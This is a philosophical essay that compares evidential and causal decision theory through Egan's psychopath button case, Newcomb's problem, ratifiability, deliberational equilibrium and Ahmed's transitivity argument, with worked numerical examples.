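# Evidential decision theory and Egan's psychopath button

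## The button case and what each theory says about it

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she is unsure what her options will lead to. Most versions score each act by weighting the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results, then recommend the act with the highest total. Philosophers disagree about which probabilities to use. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probabilities of outcomes given the act, and so recommends the act whose performance would be the best news. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act the agent expects to cause the best results, without treating the act as evidence about what it cannot affect. In ordinary decisions the two usually agree. CDT is the prevailing view among philosophers who distinguish them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. Much of its appeal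 comes from puzzles in which following EDT looks foolish.

The psychopath button is a puzzle of the opposite sort. *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (Egan 2005, published in the *Philosophical Review* in 2007) describes a choice in which following CDT looks foolish and following EDT does not. If CDT does fail there, the failure may count against causalism, the broader doctrine that rational choice must consider what acts cause and not only what they indicate. It may also support EDT, though that is a further conclusion, which Egan did not draw.

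### Paul's choice

Paul can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. He thinks it would be much better to live in a world without them. He is also quite confident that only a psychopath would press such a button, and he very strongly prefers living among psychopaths to dying. Should he press it?

Egan argues that pressing the button would be irrational, and he invites readers to put their theories aside and imagine themselves in Paul's position. In a companion case, a would-be assassin knows that most people who shoot have a brain lesion that spoils their aim. Some readers reported no clear intuition about the assassin, but Egan writes that pretty much everyone shared his intuition about the button. *Egan and Agents*, a 2015 article in the journal *Synthese*, mentions informal polls of philosophers with no training in decision theory, who strongly agreed with him. Neither report amounts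 to a survey, and a popular intuition can be wrong, but the reports do indicate that other people share Egan's.

Pressing the button kills all psychopaths, but it does not make Paul one. He already is or is not a psychopath when he reaches the button. Pressing is evidence that he is one, and so evidence that pressing will kill him. It matters that pressing does not cause his psychopathy, because if the button instead turned people into psychopaths and then killed them, CDT would recommend not pressing it, and there would be no puzzle.

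*Problems for Decision Theories* (2008), a blog post on Egan's paper, gives a version with the same structure as Paul's case but without the killing. Some people have a condition that makes television turn their brains to mush, and most people who decide to watch television have it. You would enjoy watching, and you think you probably don't have the condition.

### The two formulas

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The conditional credence in K given A, written C(K | A), is C(K & A) divided by C(A), provided that C(A) is above zero. Paul's conviction that only a psychopath would press the button is a high conditional credence that he is a psychopath given that he presses. He can hold it and still think he probably isn't a psychopath, as long as he also thinks he probably won't press.

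Egan states both theories in terms that he takes from David Lewis, one of the philosophers who developed CDT. A dependency hypothesis is a full account of how the things you care about depend causally on what you do. Paul needs only two. On one he is a psychopath, and pressing would kill him along with the others. On the other he is not, and pressing would rid the world of psychopaths and leave him alive. Write v(K & A) for the value of doing A when hypothesis K is true. EDT then gives an act the value

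V(A) = Σ C(K | A) × v(K & A)

and CDT gives it the value

U(A) = Σ C(K) × v(K & A)

where each sum runs over all the hypotheses K. The outcomes and their values are the same in both. The only difference lies in the weights: EDT uses a fresh set for each act, namely your credences on the supposition that you perform it, while CDT uses your present credences for every act alike.

### Newcomb's problem

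The standard illustration of the difference is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb invented and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. You may take only an opaque box, or take both it and a transparent box that contains $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already forecast your choice. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast that you would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

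| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose you value money in proportion to its amount and believe the predictor is right 99 times in 100, whichever choice you make. Taking one box then has an EDT value of 0.99 × 1,000,000, or 990,000. Taking both has a value of 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000, or 11,000. EDT therefore recommends taking one box, as it would for any predictor more than about 50.05% accurate. For CDT, let p be your present credence that the million is there. Taking one box is worth 1,000,000p and taking both is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, so CDT recommends taking both whatever p is.

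Causal dominance, a principle that many people find hard to deny, underlies the CDT calculation. Under this principle, one act is better than another if it does better in every state of the world that the choice cannot affect. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why the restriction to states the choice cannot affect is essential. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he had better not study. The reasoning is bad because studying affects whether he passes. In Newcomb's problem, the choice cannot affect whether the money is in the box, and taking the second box adds $1,000 either way.

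Lewis charged that EDT endorses "an irrational policy of managing the news". Someone who leaves the $1,000 behind gets welcome evidence about the opaque box but does nothing to fill it. Some philosophers still favour one box, mainly because people who take one box end up richer. Causalists reply that the predictor is rewarding irrationality. *Egan and Agents* suggests that medical versions of the problem allow a more confident verdict. In the Smoking Lesion, smoking is only a symptom of a condition that causes cancer, yet EDT seems to recommend not smoking. Egan writes that such examples converted many philosophers, including him, to CDT.

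### The calculation for the button

To apply the formulas to Paul we need numbers. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*, a commentary on a book by Arif Ahmed, uses a convenient set:

| | Psychopath | Not a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Press | −90 | 10 |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 |

Suppose Paul's credence that he is a psychopath is 0.05 overall, 0.95 given that he presses the button, and 0.0125 given that he refrains. These figures are consistent if his credence that he will press is 0.04, since 0.04 × 0.95 + 0.96 × 0.0125 = 0.05. Because his credence given pressing is 0.95, his overall credence can be as low as 0.05 only if he is at least 94% sure that he will not press.

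CDT uses the 0.05. Pressing is worth 0.05 × (−90) + 0.95 × 10, which is −4.5 + 9.5, or 5. Refraining is worth 0, so pressing wins. EDT uses the 0.95. Pressing is worth 0.95 × (−90) + 0.05 × 10, which is −85.5 + 0.5, or −85. Refraining is again worth 0, and this time it wins easily. (The 0.0125 drops out of the EDT comparison, because refraining is worth the same whatever Paul is.)

Let p be the credence that Paul is a psychopath that a theory uses to evaluate pressing. Pressing is worth −90p + 10(1 − p), or 10 − 100p, which is above zero exactly when p is below 0.1. Both theories therefore recommend pressing when p is below 0.1 and refraining when it is above. An evidentialist and a causalist can agree about how bad death is, how good a world without psychopaths would be and how much risk is worth running, and still reach different verdicts, because the causalist puts Paul's risk at 5% and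 the evidentialist puts it at 95%.

The theories therefore disagree only when the threshold lies between the two credences. If pressing were weak evidence and raised Paul's credence only to 0.08, both theories would recommend it. If death were less terrible or the benefit greater, the threshold would rise, and with a large enough benefit EDT would also recommend pressing despite the 95% risk. Egan also notes that an act that will probably turn out badly can still be worth doing if the unlikely good outcome is good enough. Paul's very strong aversion to dying rules this out.

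### Why neither act is ratifiable

If Paul decides not to press the button, his decision is evidence that he is not a psychopath. Pressing would therefore probably have been safe, and he has reason to wish he had pressed. If he decides to press, he has reason to wish he had not.

Richard Jeffrey, the main architect of EDT, introduced the relevant idea, ratifiability, in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision*. A ratifiable act is one that still looks best once you suppose that you have decided on it. *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (Skyrms 1990) gives a precise definition that draws on both EDT and CDT. An act A is ratifiable if it scores at least as well as every alternative when you apply the CDT formula using your credences given that you will do A, instead of your present credences. The values for Paul are as follows.

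| | Supposing that he will press | Supposing that he will refrain |
|---|---|---|
| Value of pressing | −85 | 8.75 |
| Value of refraining | 0 | 0 |

An act is ratifiable if it has the highest figure in its own column. Pressing is 85 lower than refraining in the first column, and refraining is 8.75 lower than pressing in the second, so neither act is ratifiable.

In the same table, EDT evaluates each act on the supposition that Paul performs it, so it compares the −85 at the top left with the 0 at the bottom right and does not use the 8.75. CDT averages the two figures for pressing, weighted by how likely Paul thinks each choice is: 0.04 × (−85) + 0.96 × 8.75 = 5. CDT therefore favours pressing almost entirely because of the figure that supposes Paul will not press.

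That Paul would regret pressing cannot explain why EDT recommends refraining, since he would regret refraining too. EDT also recommends an unratifiable act in Newcomb's problem. It recommends taking one box, although taking both is the only ratifiable act, since even someone who has settled on one box should expect to do $1,000 better with two. Jeffrey introduced ratifiability to correct such verdicts, hoping to get the causalist's answer without putting causation into the theory.

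Egan considered and rejected a rule called lexical ratificationism. As the post *Problems for Decision Theories* explains, an agent following this rule never chooses an unratifiable option when a ratifiable one is available, and follows EDT when none is. Paul has no ratifiable option in the button case, so the rule recommends refraining only because EDT does. Egan rejected the rule because of an objection from the philosopher Anil Gupta, in which the options are smoking cigars, smoking cigarettes and not smoking. Most cigar smokers have a condition that would make cigarettes better for them and giving up smoking very harmful. Most cigarette smokers have a condition that would make cigars better for them and giving up very harmful. Non-smokers do best not smoking, so not smoking is the only ratifiable option, yet it seems to be the one option that somebody inclined towards cigars should avoid.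 The post replies that only the final decision is evidence of a condition, so a person whom the rule persuades not to smoke learns that not smoking is probably safe for her. Egan answered that it would still be bizarre to tell a committed cigar smoker that he should have abstained. This disagreement does not affect the button case, because it concerns choices where a ratifiable option exists.

### How the button differs from Newcomb's problem

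In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is better whether or not the million is in the opaque box. In the button case, by contrast, Paul should refrain if he is a psychopath and press if he is not. Neither act is better in both states, so causal dominance gives no verdict, and a causalist who wants one has to rely on credences. If Paul's credence that he is a psychopath is 0.05, CDT favours pressing, and at 0.2 it would favour refraining.

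Because of this, accepting causal dominance does not commit anyone to pressing. A philosopher can consistently hold that you should take the extra $1,000 in Newcomb's problem and that Paul should not press the button. She would be rejecting the way CDT weighs the states when the best act depends on them.

Lewis's complaint about EDT in Newcomb's problem does not carry over to the button case. He objected that EDT recommends declining a good when this does nothing to prevent the evil. That describes leaving the $1,000 behind, but not refraining from pressing the button. If Paul is a psychopath, refraining saves his life by ordinary causal means. Lewis had compared the evidentialist to an ostrich, and *Egan and Agents* replies that Paul would be the ostrich if he pressed, since he would be disregarding news about what his own act was going to do to him. The reply has force, but a causalist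 need not fully accept it, because CDT works from the credences Paul has when he chooses, and he does not get the bad news until he has at least begun to lean towards pressing.

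## Whether causal decision theory really tells you to press

Egan appeals to the feeling that pressing would be foolish and offers a principle to explain it: of two options, you should not choose the one you confidently expect to cause the worse outcome. Leaving aside the exception for very lopsided payoffs, his argument runs as follows.

1. It is irrational to choose the option that you confidently expect to cause the worse outcome.
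2. Paul confidently expects that pressing would cause the worse outcome.
3. So it is irrational for Paul to press.

The principle is awkward for causalists because it is about causing. They present CDT as a formal version of the advice to do what you expect will bring about the best results, and Egan objects that the formula does not always match the advice. He gives other examples. If an infallible oracle predicts that a rabid dog will bite you, you should get vaccinated and wear thick clothes, and it would be silly to poison the neighbours' dogs in the hope of escaping the bite. A time traveller who wants a document lost in the fire at the library of Alexandria should smuggle it out beforehand. She should not try to prevent the fire, because she knows that it happened and that any attempt to stop it will fail. But until she settles on a plan, she may well think, given her skill and equipment,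 that she would succeed if she tried, and CDT evaluates her options using that opinion.

### What Paul expects

Timothy Luke Williamson replies that Paul has no such expectation about the button. Paul's credence that he is a psychopath is 0.05, so he is 95% confident that pressing would rid the world of psychopaths and leave him alive. He is pessimistic only on the supposition that he presses, in which case he is probably a psychopath and will probably die. Premise 2 is therefore true only if we judge each act on the supposition that Paul performs it, which is EDT's standard. Causalists rejected that standard because of cases like Newcomb's problem, and the argument gives them no independent reason to return to it. In *On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory* (2010), Cantwell had made the related complaint that Egan rejects CDT's evaluation by relying on a description of the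 situation that is inconsistent with the one CDT evaluates.

We could also use the supposition as we did with ratifiability, by supposing that Paul performs an act and asking whether the alternative would have been better. It probably would have been, whichever act he performs, so on this reading the principle forbids both acts and the argument as it stands still fails. To condemn only pressing, we would have to compare the two shortfalls, which are 85 for pressing and 8.75 for refraining. A theory that minimised the shortfall would recommend refraining, and it would still recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where doing so has no shortfall. So a person can accept Egan's verdict, and even a general rule that supports it, without becoming an evidentialist.

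Williamson's reply shows that the argument cannot compel a causalist. It does less to remove the intuition that Paul should not press, which people report after setting their theories aside. If that intuition is right and the causalist standard implies that he should press, the case may show that the standard is wrong. Repeating that pressing looks good by that standard does not answer this objection, so the causalist needs to show either that CDT does not recommend pressing or that the intuition deserves little trust.

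### Joyce's reply

In the calculation that favoured pressing, Paul's credence that he would press was only 0.04. Schwarz points out that this is odd if pressing is the rational choice. If Paul knew that he was rational, he would expect to press, and then he could not be confident that he was not a psychopath. He can have the stipulated credences only if he expects to act irrationally, and it is unclear how norms for ideally rational agents apply to someone who believes that about himself. Schwarz compares him to a person who never makes mistakes in factorising numbers but falsely believes that she often does, and asks how confident she should be in the factors she has just found.

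James Joyce's 2012 reply assumes only that Paul can tell which way he is leaning, whatever he thinks of his own rationality. Joyce uses the Murder Lesion, the assassin case that Egan described alongside the button. In Joyce's version, you are aiming a gun at a despot, Alfred, and have no moral qualms about killing him. If you hit him, the Crown Prince will take the throne and life in your country will improve, but if you miss, Alfred will be angry and make life much worse. You also know of a brain lesion that disposes people both to shoot and to miss. At first you think you probably don't have it, so CDT ranks shooting higher. But as you start to lean toward shooting, you gain evidence that you have the lesion and would miss.

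Joyce distinguishes two principles. Under Current Evaluation, you should always evaluate your acts by applying the CDT formula to your current credences. Under Full Information, you should act on those evaluations only if your credences take account of all the freely available evidence that is relevant to what your acts would cause. When you first consider shooting Alfred, CDT correctly scores shooting higher given your current credences. But it would be premature to shoot, because your inclination to shoot is freely available evidence about your aim, and you have not used it yet.

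There is reason to accept Full Information apart from the lesion and button cases. If you could check whether a gun was loaded without losing anything, you ought to check before relying on your first guess. Accepting the principle doesn't commit you to EDT, since the evidence matters only when it bears on what the acts would cause. In Newcomb's problem, your leanings are good evidence about what is in the opaque box, but taking both boxes is still $1,000 better whatever you learn.

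### Where deliberation settles

*Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* (Solomon 2025) describes this kind of deliberation as a loop. You calculate the CDT value of each act from your current credences, become somewhat more confident that you will do the act with the highest value, and adjust your credences about the world to match. You repeat this until nothing changes.

If Paul's credence that he will press is q, his credence that he is a psychopath is 0.95q + 0.0125(1 − q), or 0.0125 + 0.9375q. Pressing is then worth 10 minus 100 times that second credence, or 8.75 − 93.75q.

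| Credence that he will press | Credence that he is a psychopath | CDT value of pressing | EDT value of pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.05 | 5 | −85 |
| 0.08 | 0.0875 | 1.25 | −85 |
| 0.093 | 0.1 | 0 | −85 |
| 0.12 | 0.125 | −2.5 | −85 |

In the top row CDT favours pressing, so Paul leans further towards it. If he goes as far as the bottom row, CDT favours refraining and he leans back. If he moves in small enough steps, he settles where pressing and refraining are both worth 0. That happens when his credence that he is a psychopath is 0.1, which requires a credence in pressing of 0.0875 ÷ 0.9375, or about 0.093. Schwarz assumes a perfect correlation, so that all psychopaths and nobody else would press. The two credences are then equal, so Paul ends up 10% inclined to press and 90% inclined to refrain.

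The EDT column never changes because Paul's leanings affect how likely he thinks he is to press, not what pressing would indicate about whether he is a psychopath. This is an assumption of the model, and it would fail if, say, a long struggle with temptation were itself a sign of psychopathy. The theories therefore still disagree once deliberation has settled. EDT ranks pressing 85 points below refraining and forbids it, while CDT ranks the two equally. This is a less serious problem for CDT than the original one, because CDT no longer requires Paul to press.

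The reply has limits. Solomon notes that the procedure assumes that the agent loses nothing by thinking longer and that no outside event forces an early choice. If Paul had half a second to decide, the evidence in his leanings might not be available in time, and CDT would then endorse pressing, given his first credences. The same goes for an agent who cannot observe her own deliberation and learns what she has chosen only by watching her hand move. Schwarz grants that we can perhaps imagine such an agent, but he thinks real people are not like that and ideally rational agents plausibly aren't either. That seems right about such agents, but it is still hard to see why pressing should become a good idea for Paul just because he is in a hurry.

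### What it means to be undecided

Causalists who accept this picture of deliberation disagree about its result. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) starts from the maxim that it is irrational to make a decision you can foresee regretting. Paul would regret either outright decision, so Arntzenius has him make a mixed decision, which assigns a probability to each act. Schwarz similarly holds that in such cases CDT recommends indecision rather than an act. Joyce holds that the settled credences are just Paul's beliefs about what he will do, and that once he reaches them he may press or not.

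The difference matters because Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that Arntzenius miscalculates the value of mixed decisions. In Plommer's example, an animal shelter will send you two brothers, Tom and Tim, after tossing a coin to decide whether they are both cats or both dogs. You and a friend bet $100 on Tim's species, and the friend suggests a rule that you bet on "dog" if Tom is a cat and on "cat" if Tom is a dog. Each bet would be fair by itself, so the average of their values is zero, yet you are certain to lose. The average is misleading because the coin toss determines both which bet you make and whether you win it.

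Paul's mixed decision has the same defect if pressing remains a sign of psychopathy when it results from a mixed decision. At the settled point pressing and refraining are each worth 0, so any average of the two is 0. But if Paul ends up pressing, he is probably a psychopath. He has about a 0.093 chance of pressing, and given that he does, pressing is worth −85. The mixed decision is therefore worth about −7.9. He would do better to refrain, but a firm decision to refrain would make pressing look attractive again. An independent randomising device would restore the value of 0, but then pressing would no longer be a sign of psychopathy. Plommer tentatively sides with Joyce, whose proposal doesn't treat the settled state as a decision with a value of its own.

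Ahmed raises a different worry in the book that Schwarz comments on. At the settled point, Paul is indifferent between pressing and refraining, yet he is about 90% confident that he will refrain. It is unclear where this confidence comes from. If Paul has no more reason to do one than the other, he seems to be predicting his own behaviour as a spectator would, and Ahmed suggests that he has given up his agency.

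Schwarz gives two answers. One appeals to Buridan's ass, which stands between two equally attractive stacks of hay. An agent in that position can resolve to take one stack and be confident of taking it while remaining indifferent between the two. The analogy with the button is imperfect, because the hay stays equally attractive after the resolution, whereas resolving not to press would make Paul confident that pressing was safe and so end his indifference. Schwarz's other answer concedes that Paul's agency is reduced. Since Paul cannot rationally decide in favour of either act, some process below conscious reasoning has to select one. Paul controls how inclined he is, but has only probabilistic control over what his hand does. Whether this is acceptable may depend on how strange one already finds the choice, but it is at least a substantial claim about the mind, and EDT can reach a verdict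 here without it.

Even if the claim is true, CDT still permits Paul to press. Bales (2018), in *Intentions and instability*, considers this a defect in both Joyce's and Arntzenius's replies, and tries to show the stronger result that a rational causalist refrains. He proposes that decision theory evaluates intentions rather than acts. An intention settles what you will do unless you reconsider, and Bales thinks that rational people have habits about when to reconsider. They tend to do so when much more is at stake than when they formed the intention, and to keep the intention when much less is. This is why someone who resolved while sober not to drive home drunk should not reconsider after several beers just to avoid a minor inconvenience.

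Suppose Paul forms the intention to press. He does so for a modest benefit, but he then believes that his life is at stake, so he reconsiders. Given his new credences, CDT assigns pressing a value of −85, so he switches to an intention to refrain. His life now seems to be out of danger and he stands to lose only the modest benefit, so he does not reconsider again. If Paul can foresee all this, he has no reason to form the intention to press, because he would only have the trouble of abandoning it.

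This gives the verdict most people want, but only because of the rule about reconsidering. Once Paul intends to refrain, the CDT formula gives pressing a value of up to 8.75, and he refrains only because he does not consult the formula again. Bales also discusses a competing rule, under which a rational person does not reconsider an intention in response to changes she anticipated when she formed it. Paul can anticipate that intending to press will make him think he is a psychopath, so under that rule he might still press.

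### How far to trust the intuition

Causalists can also question the judgment that pressing is irrational. Williamson suggests that risk aversion may explain it. Pressing is a gamble with Paul's life and refraining is safe, and people often prefer a safe option to a gamble with a higher expected value. Solomon develops the suggestion using a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. To evaluate a gamble with two outcomes, you start with the value of the worse one and add the possible improvement, multiplied by a function of its probability. A risk-neutral agent uses the probability itself, while a risk-averse agent might use its square.

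For a risk-neutral Paul, pressing is worth −90 + 100 × 0.95, or 5. If he is cautious and squares the 0.95, it is worth −90 + 100 × 0.9025, or 0.25, so pressing is still slightly better than not pressing. Solomon's example sets death at −1,000 and the benefit at 100, and there the same degree of caution lowers the value of pressing from 45 to −7.25. With the payoffs used here, a slightly more cautious Paul who cubed the probability would value pressing at about −4.3. All these calculations use his unconditional credence of 0.05, as CDT requires.

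Caution also changes the agent's final credence in pressing. In Solomon's example, the agent becomes certain that he will refrain, partly because he keeps a 5% credence in being a psychopath even on the supposition that he refrains. Paul's corresponding figure is 1.25%. If Paul squares probabilities, his credence in pressing settles at about 0.04, which is less than half the risk-neutral figure but not zero.

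Solomon thinks that causalists can use this result whatever they think of risk aversion. If they consider it rational, they can adopt a risk-averse CDT and agree that Paul should refrain. Otherwise, they can dismiss the intuition as irrational, along with the preferences in Allais's puzzle. In that puzzle, many people give up some expected value to get a guaranteed prize but take the riskier lottery when neither option is safe. Solomon also counts it in the explanation's favour that it doesn't apply everywhere. In Death in Damascus, an older unstable case, you must choose between two cities and believe that Death is waiting in whichever one you will choose. Both cities carry the same risks, so risk aversion gives you no reason to prefer either.

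Risk aversion is probably part of the explanation, but seems unlikely to be all of it. Suppose Paul starts with a credence of only 0.01 that he is a psychopath, but is still 95% sure that he is one if he presses. Squaring the probability now gives pressing a value of about 8, so a cautious causalist should press without much hesitation. Yet the thought that only a psychopath would press the button seems as worrying as before. Solomon rightly observes that any sensible theory, EDT included, must recommend pressing when the risk is low enough, but EDT measures the risk by the conditional credence, which is still 95%, and the intuition appears to depend on that credence too.

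MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, proposes a different explanation, that a reasonable person may be unsure which decision theory is correct and should take this uncertainty into account. In the running example, CDT initially puts pressing 5 ahead of refraining, and EDT puts it 85 behind. If these values can be placed on a single scale, someone who weighted each figure by her credence in the theory would refrain if her credence in EDT exceeded 5/90, or about 6%. A fairly convinced causalist could then agree that Paul should not press. MacAskill argues that taking such uncertainty seriously supports the causal approach.

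Williamson also doubts that readers imagine the case as Egan describes it. Paul is supposed to have strong evidence that he is not a psychopath, and a single press is supposed to overturn it. To move his credence from 0.05 to 0.95, pressing must be 361 times as likely for a psychopath as for anyone else. On the running numbers, a psychopath has a 76% chance of pressing and anyone else has about a 0.2% chance. These credences are consistent, but it is hard to imagine having them about oneself. If Paul's evidence is a lifetime of ordinary affection and remorse, then after pressing he might sensibly conclude that he was one of the rare exceptions. His conditional credence would then be much lower than 0.95, and if it were below 0.1, EDT would recommend pressing too. If his evidence is weak enough for one press to overturn, perhaps he should never have been so confident, and with a starting credence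 above 0.1, CDT would recommend refraining. Readers who unwittingly imagine Paul with weak evidence would be right to say that he should not press, but their answer would not count against CDT.

This doubt is strongest for psychopathy, because people have plenty of evidence from their own lives about whether they are psychopaths. It is weaker for the version in which television destroys the brains of people with an undetected condition, since a person might have no evidence about whether she has it except how common it is and what her viewing habits suggest. In Bales's variant, the button deactivates androids, and the person deciding whether to press it might be one without knowing it. He too finds it plausible that she should not press. Neither variant involves killing people for having a psychiatric condition, so if readers react to them as they do to Paul's case, moral distaste cannot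 be the main source of the intuition either.

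## Ahmed's argument that the button adds nothing to Newcomb's problem

Arif Ahmed is a leading defender of EDT, but he thinks Egan's case cannot refute any causalist whom Newcomb's problem has not already refuted. His reason is that a causalist who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem should also press the button.

Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argued that Egan's cases refute CDT only if the familiar Newcomb cases already do, and so add nothing to the case against it. *Push the Button* (Ahmed 2012) supports this with an argument from transitivity, the principle that anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to W should prefer X to W, and concludes that CDT survives. The argument reappears in chapter 3 of Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), although the book as a whole argues that causal beliefs have no special role in decision. The two aims are compatible because chapter 3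 is about people who agree that causation matters to rational choice but think that CDT misdescribes how. If they have no stable causalist alternative to CDT, Ahmed's other objections to CDT, which involve bets about the past and quantum-mechanical devices, count against causalism in general.

### Two buttons and three choices

A is Egan's button, and Z is doing nothing. Button B also kills all psychopaths, but pressing it reduces the payoff by 1 and is not evidence of psychopathy.

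| | Psychopath | Not a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Press A | −90 | 10 |
| Press B | −91 | 9 |
| Do nothing (Z) | 0 | 0 |

Suppose first that Paul can only press B or do nothing. His credence that he is a psychopath is 0.05 either way, so B is worth 0.05 × (−91) + 0.95 × 9, or 4. EDT and CDT both recommend pressing it.

Now suppose Paul must press one of the two buttons. The psychopaths will die either way, and pressing A saves him the fee whether or not he is one of them. This is Newcomb's problem with different payoffs. Pressing A, like taking both boxes, is evidence that he is in the worse state, but it is better by a fixed amount whichever state he is in. Since Paul cannot affect the state, causal dominance favours A.

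If Paul prefers A to B and B to Z, transitivity requires him to prefer A to Z. The choice between A and Z is Egan's case. Causal dominance doesn't settle that choice directly, but Ahmed uses B as an intermediate option to argue from dominance to pressing.

Somebody who takes both boxes but agrees with Egan about the button would prefer A to B, B to Z and Z to A. If she kept those preferences when all three options were available, she would have no best choice, because she would prefer another option to each. She might also swap Z for B, B for A and A for Z, paying a little each time, and end up with Z again but poorer. Ahmed considers such a violation of transitivity untenable.

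EDT avoids the circle because it values B at about 4, Z at 0 and A at −85. The value for B assumes that Paul's credence that he is a psychopath, given that he presses B, is still 0.05, but B ranks first as long as that credence is below 0.09. The evidentialist agrees with Egan that Paul should not press A, but she has to prefer B to A, which means giving up 1 unit of value to avoid evidence that Paul is a psychopath. CDT also avoids the circle if it uses 0.05 throughout, since it then values A at 5, B at 4 and Z at 0. The argument is a problem only for people who want to take both boxes and leave the button alone, but that combination is probably common.

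### Whether preferences can change with the menu

The argument assumes that Paul's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available. Schwarz rejects this assumption because the values CDT assigns to options depend on what Paul expects to do, which in turn depends on his menu, the set of options open to him. The table gives these values after Paul's deliberation has settled, using the same conditional credences as before.

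| Menu | Credence that he is a psychopath | A | B | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.95 | −85 | −86 | |
| B or Z | 0.05 | | 4 | 0 |
| A or Z | 0.1 | 0 | | 0 |
| A, B or Z | 0.1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

If Paul must press A or B, he expects to follow CDT and press A, so he becomes 95% confident that he is a psychopath. A is then worth −85 to him and B −86, so he still prefers A. If his only options are pressing A and doing nothing, his credence settles at 0.1 and the two options tie at 0. Because A's value changes with the options available, his preferences from different sets of options do not combine into a single ranking.

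Weirich (2015) makes the objection more generally in a review of *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. A change in the options can change the grounds of a preference, and transitivity applies only while the grounds stay constant. For example, a diner who prefers steak to fish may change her mind on hearing that the restaurant also serves oysters, because this suggests that the chef cooks seafood well. In Paul's case, the extra option is informative because of what he might do with it.

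Weirich also suggests that a causalist can separate evaluating acts from choosing among them. She can grant that pressing A has the higher CDT value and still advise against it, because its value is so low on the supposition that Paul presses it. This gives Egan's verdict, but the same comparison favours taking one box in Newcomb's problem. A causalist who relies on it in Egan's case therefore needs a reason not to rely on it in Newcomb's.

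Schwarz also worries about the forced choice between A and B. The psychopaths die whichever button Paul presses, so it is unclear why pressing A to save the fee should be a sign of psychopathy. Schwarz thinks the case makes sense only if psychopaths tend to follow CDT. If pressing A were no evidence of psychopathy when the alternative was B, EDT would value A at 5 and B at 4 on that menu, while still preferring B to Z and Z to A on the others. The evidentialist would then also have circular preferences and would need to appeal to the change of menu. Ahmed prevents this by stipulating that A is a bad sign on every menu. This fixes the values that EDT uses, but the values that CDT uses can still vary with Paul's expectations about his own choice.

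The reply based on menus is coherent, but the last row of the table shows a drawback. With all three options available, Schwarz's causalist ends up about 90% inclined to do nothing, about 10% inclined to press A and not at all inclined to press B. Yet B was 4 better than doing nothing when A was unavailable, and neither the effects of B nor what it indicates has changed. Paul's credence that he is a psychopath has changed, and nearly nine-tenths of it now comes from the possibility that he will press A. He rejects B largely because of what pressing A would indicate about him. A causalist can answer that Paul is less sure in this situation that he is not a psychopath, and that he should act on the credences he has. Still, many people who find EDT's verdict on the original button attractive will probably prefer its verdict here, which is to pay the fee and press B.

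Williamson's point is harder for causalists to set aside. If B were free, A and B would have the same effects in every state and differ only in what they indicate, so for a causalist they would be the same option. Everyone agrees that Paul should press a free B if the alternative is doing nothing, and it is hard to see how a causalist can then tell him not to press A. Schwarz could reply that CDT assigns the two buttons equal value at any given credence, and that only Paul's information differs between the menus. That seems adequate for a causalist such as Joyce, who permits Paul to press A once his credences have settled. It is not enough for a causalist who agrees with Egan that pressing is irrational, because she has to treat A as worse than doing nothing even where CDT assigns A and doing nothing equal value, and her only possible objection to A is what it indicates.

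It may be a mistake to expect any theory to give the attractive answer in every such case. In *Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes*, Briggs (2010) interprets decision rules as voting rules for an agent's possible future selves and argues that no rule can satisfy everything we want of it.

### Noonan's reversal

Ahmed's conditional says that if taking both boxes is rational, so is pressing the button. A convinced two-boxer can conclude that she should press. Harold Noonan (2015), in *Two Boxing Is Not the Rational Option*, accepts the conditional and draws the opposite conclusion:

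1. If taking both boxes is rational in Newcomb's problem, then pressing is rational in the button case.
2. Pressing is not rational in the button case.
3. So taking both boxes is not rational in Newcomb's problem.

If this argument works, the button does add something. People disagree much less about the button than about Newcomb's problem, and the conditional would let the judgment about the button count against causal dominance in Newcomb's problem too. Someone undecided about the boxes but sure that Paul should not press the button would have a reason to take one box.

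Noonan supports premise 1 with a slightly different argument from Ahmed's. He starts with all three options available. A two-boxer must then regard B as definitely inferior to A, because A does better in both states. Noonan holds that Z is also definitely inferior to B, for the same reason as when they were the only two options. So unless every option is irrational, A is a rational choice. Removing B leaves Egan's case, and removing an inferior option cannot make A inferior if it wasn't already. Noonan concludes only that pressing A is *a* rational choice, not that Paul must press. This is enough for his argument because premise 2 denies even this, and it means that his argument conflicts with Joyce's version of CDT as well as the simpler one.

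Schwarz's causalist can resist at two places. She can deny that Z is inferior to B on the full menu, where the settled values were 0 and −1. She can also accept Noonan's exception, that no option is rational to choose, since she thinks Paul should remain undecided. Noonan considers somebody who has become convinced he will choose the counterpart of A. He concedes that this person must think the counterpart of Z would turn out better than the counterpart of B, but insists that he can still use the original argument for B. This is not very convincing, because the original argument relied on Paul probably not being a psychopath, and somebody who expects to press A no longer believes that.

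For premise 2, Noonan thinks only one thing could justify taking both boxes: the two-boxer knows in advance that she will get more than she would have got from one box, whatever the opaque box contains. Paul knows nothing similar about pressing the button, so this justification does not carry over to his case.

The causalist will object that Paul's 95% confidence that he is not a psychopath gives him another reason to press. Noonan answers that Paul cannot rationally aim to press and survive, because he is almost certain that this won't happen whatever he does. In the running example, his credence that he will press and survive is 0.04 × 0.05, or 0.002. If he pressed, Paul would give up the certainty of an acceptable life for a small chance of a slightly better one.

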